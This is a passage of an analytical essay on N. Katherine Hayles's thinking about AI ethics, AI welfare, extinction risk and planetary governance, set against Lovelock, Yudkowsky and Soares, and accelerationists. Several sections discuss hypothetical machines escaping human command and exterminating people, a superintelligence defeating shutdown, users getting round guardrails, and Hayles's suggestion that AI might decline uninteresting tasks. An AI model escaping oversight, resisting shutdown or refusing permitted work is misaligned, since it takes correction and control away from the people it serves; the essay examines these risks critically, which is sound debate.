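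Hayles describes this as "a sort of zero-sum game", but that is too strong as a general rule. History partly supports Lowe, because after Britain abolished slavery, planters brought indentured laborers from India to the Caribbean. But opponents of slavery also appealed to natural rights. Eleanor Drage, a co-host of The Good Robot, compared Hayles with Paul Gilroy, a race theorist who tries to redeem humanism through its origins in the abolition movement.

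Hayles wants to rethink three of liberal humanism's main ideas. She doubts that people have free will in the usual sense when they act within assemblages that include AI. She questions rationality because nonconscious cognition doesn't work like a syllogism, and individualism because humans are holobionts. These reasons support qualifying the three ideas more than abandoning them. A driver who follows a navigation app can still ignore it, and Hayles's own argument about Anna Karenina depends on people sometimes deciding as individuals.

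Hayles takes her doubts about self-ownership further in her reading of Annalee Newitz's novel *Autonomous* (2017). In the novel, companies hold conscious robots in indenture, supposedly for ten years, to recover the cost of making them. This practice then becomes the legal basis for indenturing humans. One character's mother sold him when he was five, and his contract was later auctioned from owner to owner. For Hayles, a robot that is both a person and a product undermines the assumption that conscious beings own themselves.

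A liberal could reply that the robots are wronged because they are denied self-ownership, and that they should be granted it. Hayles proposes much the same remedy when she supports equal rights for sentient robots. She may object less to liberal rights than to the fact that only a narrow group of beings has enjoyed them.

Hayles also still holds that humans have abilities no other species has. They write symphonies, construct mathematical proofs, build telescopes and send rockets to the moon, and she told The Good Robot that it would be silly to deny this. For her, the difficulty is to recognize these abilities without losing respect for other cognitive beings. Her ethics also depends on these abilities, because only a species that can think about the planet as a whole can take responsibility for it.

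Hayles points out that AI can now match or surpass humans in many respects. This makes it awkward to argue that superior cognition justifies domination, because humans would then have to accept the rule of any AI that became cognitively superior to them.

### Responsibility in cognitive assemblages

Responsibility is harder to assign when people and machines act together. In *Ethics for cognitive assemblages*, Hayles (2022) observes that these assemblages of people and machines now do most of the work in developed countries. They distribute cognition, agency and intentions among many participants, while most ethical frameworks still focus on individual humans. She considers how to account for responsibility when an algorithm is involved, how to reduce the harms specific to assemblages, and whether designers could enable algorithms to evolve ethical norms. She also asks whether computational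 agents might deserve ethical consideration themselves.

*Ethics for Cognitive Assemblages* cites press reports on the Boeing 737 Max, which had two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The plane's flight-control software relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing's engineers had designed the system this way, and regulators had approved the plane.

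Anyone looking for one guilty person would miss most of what went wrong. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him. But the case also supports an objection to Hayles. If agency belongs to the whole assemblage, each person in it can blame someone else, or blame the software, which cannot pay compensation or go to prison.

Pope Leo XIV raised a related concern in October 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Catholic World News reported his remarks in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Company law gives some reason to share his concern. Because the law treats a company as a person, its shareholders usually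 don't have to pay its debts. If an AI system had legal personhood, its owner might similarly try to make the system liable, even though it has no money.

Hayles told Damiani that it is "a disastrous mistake" to think that human agency is the only agency in a cognitive assemblage. This is a claim about what causes outcomes, and one can accept it while holding only people accountable. Her description of humans as guardians supports that reading, since it makes humans responsible even for the welfare of technical beings. According to Larsen, she also wants AI regulated to protect human safety and rights.

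She and the Pope therefore disagree less than they first appear to, at least about today's systems. Her account still needs a way to divide responsibility among the people in an assemblage. One reasonable rule would place most of it on those who could have foreseen the harm and had the power to prevent it. In the Boeing case, those would be the people who designed and approved a system that relied on one sensor, rather than the pilots, who had minutes to work out what it was doing.

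### What people might owe an AI

If humans are guardians of technical beings too, it matters whether an AI has any welfare to protect. Hayles approached the question through fiction in a 2026 guest lecture, which the University of Copenhagen's *Literary Theory of Mind and LLM Fictions* summarizes. Theory of mind is the ability to imagine what someone else is thinking. Psychologists often test it with false beliefs, for instance by asking a child where a person will look for a toy that was moved in that person's absence. The psychologist Gordon Gallup proposed about forty years ago that theory of mind is strongly correlated with self-awareness, or even requires it. Studies of animals such as chimpanzees support the correlation, but the evidence that theory of mind requires self-awareness is mixed.

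Hayles and her collaborators had GPT-5 write ten stories and analyzed them with techniques that literary critics use to study characters' states of mind. They found a strong correlation with forms of awareness. But they concluded from the model's cognitive capacities that it has no persistent sense of self, no emotions and no introspective knowledge of the hardware and software it runs on. It learned about selfhood from human texts and attributes what it learned to its own functions, adapting it to its own umwelt. Hayles calls this awareness of human awareness "inverse awareness".

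Ten stories from one model are a small sample. A more serious problem is that GPT-5 learned from a great deal of writing about people imagining one another's thoughts, so it could write a perceptive story whether or not it was aware of anything. Because chimpanzees can't learn to pass a theory-of-mind test by reading, Gallup's correlation may not carry over from animals to language models. The stories are better evidence of what the model has learned about human selves, which is also the part of Hayles's conclusion that "inverse awareness" describes best.

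Hayles is more cautious in the lecture than in some of her earlier remarks. In 2025 she told Love & Philosophy that AI "is aware of itself", though not conscious in the human sense. She didn't think it was constructing a self yet, but considered this "a real possibility" once new designs gave it lasting memories that it could revise. She also said that only conscious beings, including dogs and cats, should count as having selves. These statements imply that an AI with a self would be conscious. In 2023 she had written that she wasn't persuaded artificial consciousness would ever be possible, although she wouldn't rule it out.

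Memory alone would not be enough. Storing a user's dietary preferences gives a chatbot no more of a self than a restaurant's reservation book has. Hayles's suggestion is more plausible for a system that remembers its own past actions and changes its view of itself as a result, but such a system might still feel nothing.

By Hayles's account, GPT-5 has no emotions that people could hurt, so it is hard to say what a guardian of its welfare should do. She does propose letting AI systems turn down problems that don't interest them, but according to BSLS, her reason is that creativity doesn't come from following rules. The proposal therefore concerns what AI could create rather than what people owe it.

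Hayles is much firmer about conscious robots. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a mother buys Klara, a robot "Artificial Friend", for her sick daughter, Josie. A procedure meant to make Josie more intelligent caused her illness, and it has already killed her sister. The mother secretly plans for Klara to inhabit a robot copy of Josie if the girl dies. Josie recovers, and Klara ends up in a junkyard, unable to move and going over her memories.

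Hayles sees an obvious injustice in this ending and criticizes Ishiguro for not confronting what rights a conscious robot should have. She allows that he may have wanted to make readers angry on Klara's behalf. That seems the better reading, because Klara narrates the whole novel, and readers who know her don't need a discussion of rights to see that the family has treated her badly.

Hayles prefers Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019). Charlie, the narrator, buys a robot called Adam and later kills him with a hammer. Charlie faces no legal punishment. But the mathematician Alan Turing, who is still alive in McEwan's alternative England, tells him that he tried to destroy a sentient life and that buying Adam was no excuse. "Hurrah for Turing, I want to say," Hayles writes. She reads the scene as putting conscious robots in the same position as slaves, who were also property and should have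 had equal rights.

Turing has no doubt that Adam was sentient, but Charlie reflects that nobody could verify a robot's inner life. His uncertainty is closer to what people would face outside fiction. Klara's narration persuades readers that she has feelings, yet a language model could produce the same kind of narration, and Hayles believes GPT-5 has no feelings. If a future AI asked for rights, its description of its own suffering would not be enough to show that it was conscious. Researchers would also have to examine how the system worked, and they don't yet agree on what to look for.

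## Lovelock's cooperative machines, AI risk and governance

In the novels Hayles discusses, people mistreat conscious robots. She considers the opposite danger through a prediction by the English scientist James Lovelock, best known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things and their surroundings together keep the earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted that intelligent machines would write their own code, outgrow human control and then enlist humans as partners. Overheating would threaten the machines too, so they would want help keeping the earth cool.

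Hayles responds to Lovelock on page 99 of *Bacteria to AI*, which she described for a blog. She calls his prediction "wistful". Given how much humans have already warmed the planet, she thinks it highly unlikely that machines "entirely free of human commands" would suddenly want humans as partners, and far more likely that they would try to exterminate humans as soon as possible.

Lovelock based his optimism on the machines' self-interest. He regarded organic life as the earth's cooling system, because plants and algae take carbon dioxide out of the air. Machines that understood this would protect living things without anyone programming them to be kind. But that self-interest gives them a reason to keep forests and plankton, not people, who do little of the cooling and cause most of the recent warming. Hayles's point seems to be that a machine that cared only about the temperature might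 well see humans as the problem.

Lovelock's machines would not necessarily exterminate humans, however. Capable machines might find it easier to replace coal plants than to fight eight billion people, and killing people would be reckless as long as the machines needed them to make chips. Hayles's claim is safest as the comparative one that Lovelock's machines would be more likely to attack humans than to recruit them. One can accept that without expecting such machines to exist.

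Hayles doesn't dwell on the forecast either. On the same page she turns from "the risky game of prediction" and says people already know that algorithms affect human decisions at many levels and that people now act together with AI in many areas of life.

### Extinction and its causes

In interviews since the book came out, Hayles has sounded both more hopeful and more alarmed. She told The Good Robot that AI could be "a complete game-changing technology if it matures in a beneficial way", though it also carries serious risks. For her, a good technology helps people empathize with other species and leads them away from anthropocentrism. A dangerous system could pass this unusual test. For example, a model that translated whale calls might help people empathize with whales and also help someone design a weapon.

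In *The end of being human*, which she published before the book, Hayles warned that bad actors could misuse language models, and that the models might develop something like awareness and pursue their own purposes, "Terminators for real". She told Damiani that the growing interaction of biology with technology, as in gene editing, presents "existential risks" along with enormous opportunities. On Love & Philosophy, she said that the risks of AI should not dominate the picture, but later in the conversation she judged humans more likely to become extinct than to survive, mainly because of environmental damage and a nationalism that excludes outsiders.

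These statements don't contradict each other. Her hopes for AI depend on its maturing well, her remark about extermination applies only to machines that have escaped human command, and her forecast of extinction rests mostly on the environment. But she never estimates how likely machines of Lovelock's kind are. If they would probably try to kill everyone, even a modest chance of building them would justify giving AI risk a lot of weight. She said on *unSILOed* that AI seems to be evolving toward survival as a purpose, which makes that chance harder to dismiss.

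Her forecast of extinction also needs more support than she gives it. She appeals partly to the history of species, more than 99% of which are extinct. But a mammal species typically lasts about a million years, so on that record extinction is almost certain eventually but very unlikely in any one century. Her warning that humanity may have only about a hundred years left therefore has to rest on the environmental argument alone, and climate change could kill a great many people and ruin whole regions without killing everyone.

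The philosopher Toby Ord ranked the dangers differently in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated that climate change has about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and that AI that doesn't share human goals has about a one in ten chance. These are one person's estimates, but Hayles gives no argument for the opposite order.

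In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles predicts that humans and AI will evolve together "short of environmental collapse or nuclear war". She doesn't mention AI itself as something that could prevent this. By contrast, a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* sets that statement against President Trump's approach to AI.

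Nationalism could connect her concerns about AI and climate change. Countries that fear one another have reason to build powerful AI quickly and to skip precautions that might let a rival get ahead, just as they have reason to leave expensive emissions cuts to others. Hayles doesn't make this connection, but it would give her a better argument for international control of AI than any forecast of machines' future goals.

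### Planetary governance and deliberate hope

Hayles's main political remedy is "strong methods of planetary governance", which she told Love & Philosophy would require people to go much further than the United Nations. She had already called for planetary controls and institutions in *The end of being human*, but added that humanity's response to its environmental crises so far gave little reason for optimism.

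Hayles doesn't explain who would run these institutions or what they could do to a country that refused to cooperate. These details matter for AI because the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, can each veto any binding UN Security Council resolution. A body strong enough to restrain them would need powers that both have always refused to give up, so she would have to show why they would change their minds.

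A narrower treaty might be easier to reach. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. It did this without a world government. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while a country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious substitute.

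Hayles is even less specific about AI itself. She wants regulation that protects human safety and rights, and she has written about how to assign responsibility when people and algorithms act together. But in these interviews and essays she doesn't say whether governments should test models before release, license developers, pause training or make companies pay for the harm their systems cause. Her other recent appearances had different subjects. ANU School of Cybernetics' *N. Katherine Hayles visits School of Cybernetics* describes a talk and workshop in Canberra on human ties to nonhuman life, the umwelt of machines and the use of chatbots to interpret literature. She discussed the future of analog computing on Disintegrator's podcast episode *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026).

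Her most concrete suggestions come from her own field. For the talk *Do LLMs Understand Humans and Their Questions, or Are They "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Hayles promised to suggest ways literary criticism could help give language models "human-aligned values". Critics might notice that a model always sides with the same kind of character, or misses an unreliable narrator. For another talk, at George Washington University, she asked whether people should protect the archive of human writing from AI-written texts, and how they could do so. Both questions are useful, but neither addresses whether anyone could stop a dangerous system.

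Hayles also puts great trust in accurate information and education. She told Love & Philosophy that people are basically good at heart, and that those who understand the present situation will see paths to a better future. Such understanding would help where harm comes from ignorance, but it would help less in a race between companies, where one may understand the danger and still go ahead because it expects its competitors to do so anyway.

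Hayles's last remedy is hope. Her model for it is Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), on which she builds the last chapter of her book. The novel opens with a heat wave that kills about 20 million people in India. A small international agency in Zurich, charged with defending future generations, persuades central banks to issue a currency that rewards anyone who keeps carbon out of the atmosphere. Engineers pump water from under glaciers to slow their slide into the sea.

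Hayles told The Good Robot that the novel is "unabashedly utopian" and offers a solution, however far-fetched, to every problem. Her example was Hong Kong, where the young protesters succeed in Robinson's novel but failed in reality. She still thinks people need this kind of optimism, because the alternative is to give up and "party until the apocalypse". She said this even though she considered the American administration at the time the darkest in history.

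Her defense of hope is practical and consistent with her belief that extinction is more likely than survival. A patient with a one-in-three chance of recovery has good reason to take the medicine without believing the odds are any better, but must believe that it might work. Robinson supplies remedies detailed enough to debate. Hayles offers no equivalent for AI of the carbon currency, which would make it profitable for a company to hold back.

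The novel is also more violent than "utopian" suggests, since part of the change comes through terrorism, including drone attacks that bring down passenger jets and make people afraid to fly. Anyone who uses it as a model for planetary governance has to ask whether Robinson's institutions would have succeeded without the violence.

### Between doom and acceleration

Hayles names neither the doom-focused nor the accelerationist camp in these essays and interviews, so a comparison has to rest on her own statements. She comes closest to naming one in her essay on language models, where she says she is more interested in exploring possibilities than in "prophesying doom". But the critics she describes there worry about machines replacing human judgment, a few large companies monopolizing the technology, and disinformation weakening democracy. She considers some of these criticisms well founded.

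In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than humans at every mental task, would literally kill everyone. They say developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI performs well, without understanding what they have produced, so they can't determine what goals it will end up with. A superintelligence would pursue its own strange goals and use up the resources people need to live. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of the book, takes it to predict this within a decade, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know when it will happen.

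They also consider whether a superintelligence might keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, and conclude that it would have better options. This is a fuller answer to Lovelock than Hayles gives. Her machines reject humans for damaging the climate, so they might relent if the damage stopped, but a machine that was indifferent to people would have no such reason to spare them.

Accelerationists think delay is the greater danger. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he listed existential risk and sustainability among the ideas he opposed. JD Vance, the US vice president, made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025, saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

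| | Hayles | Yudkowsky and Soares | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Environmental collapse, with nationalism blocking a solution | A superintelligence with goals of its own | Delay, which costs lives and lets rivals win |
| Human control | People already share agency with machines but should regulate them | Impossible once a superintelligence exists | People will remain the masters of their tools |
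| What to do | Strengthen planetary governance, spread accurate information and widen care | Ban superintelligence by treaty and monitor AI chips | Build fast, with few restrictions |

The disagreement about control is partly about what the word means. Hayles is right that few people now make every decision without the help of software. A hospital that ranks its patients by algorithm has given up some control over each case, but it can still stop using the algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares fear losing the ability to shut a system down. Sharing decisions with software doesn't have to mean losing that ability, though Hayles's thought experiment about every computer stopping at once shows how dependence can erode it.

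Yudkowsky and Soares could build their reply to Hayles from her own statements. She expects machines free of human command to turn on people, and she expects users to find ways around the guardrails that companies put on their models. Yet she treats AI like "every technology", weighing its benefits against its harms. People can do that when they survive the accidents and learn from them, as they did with steam boilers and aircraft, but they could not learn from an accident that killed everyone. Hayles could answer that nobody knows whether such machines are possible, while climate damage is already happening. That is a good reason to act on the climate, but not to put off international controls on AI, which her planetary institutions could also administer.

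Hayles's quarrel with the accelerationists goes back to *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), where she described a "nightmare" of people who regard their bodies as "fashion accessories" and a dream of people who accept that they are mortal and depend on the material world. She recalled both when she spoke to Damiani in 2025. She told Electronic Book Review that the idea of uploading people into a computer to live on without bodies had struck her as "bizarre".

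The nightmare doesn't fit every accelerationist. Andreessen wants machines to augment human intelligence, as Hayles hopes language models will. But Guillaume Verdon, who helped start the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos, wrote with a collaborator in 2022 that the movement had no particular attachment to biology as a basis for intelligence. For Hayles, an intelligence without a human body would have a different umwelt, so it could not simply continue human life in another material. She disagrees with Andreessen more about nature. He calls humans "the apex predator", which is almost exactly the belief she criticizes in her book.

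An accelerationist could reply that Hayles's remedies would slow down the technology most likely to solve the problems she cares about. She credits GPT-4 with predicting how proteins fold, which helps researchers develop drugs, though the best-known system for this is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Similar tools might find better batteries or crops that survive drought, and each year of delay would mean another year without them. A planetary authority could also make mistakes or turn oppressive, and nobody could leave its jurisdiction. The energy that AI consumes gives Hayles a partial answer. Her concern about monopoly gives her a better one, since a handful of companies racing one another is also a concentration of power. But she would have to say what would keep her planetary institutions accountable.

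In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by remarking that most people had moved on from the subject. But developers and officials had kept arguing over how to regulate AI. In September 2025 Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, endorsed SB 53, a California bill that has since become law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The next month David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Hayles has reason to take Sacks's criticism seriously because she is concerned about monopoly, but her answer to Lovelock gives her a stronger reason to support such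 a law, since incident reports could give early warning of machines that escape human command.
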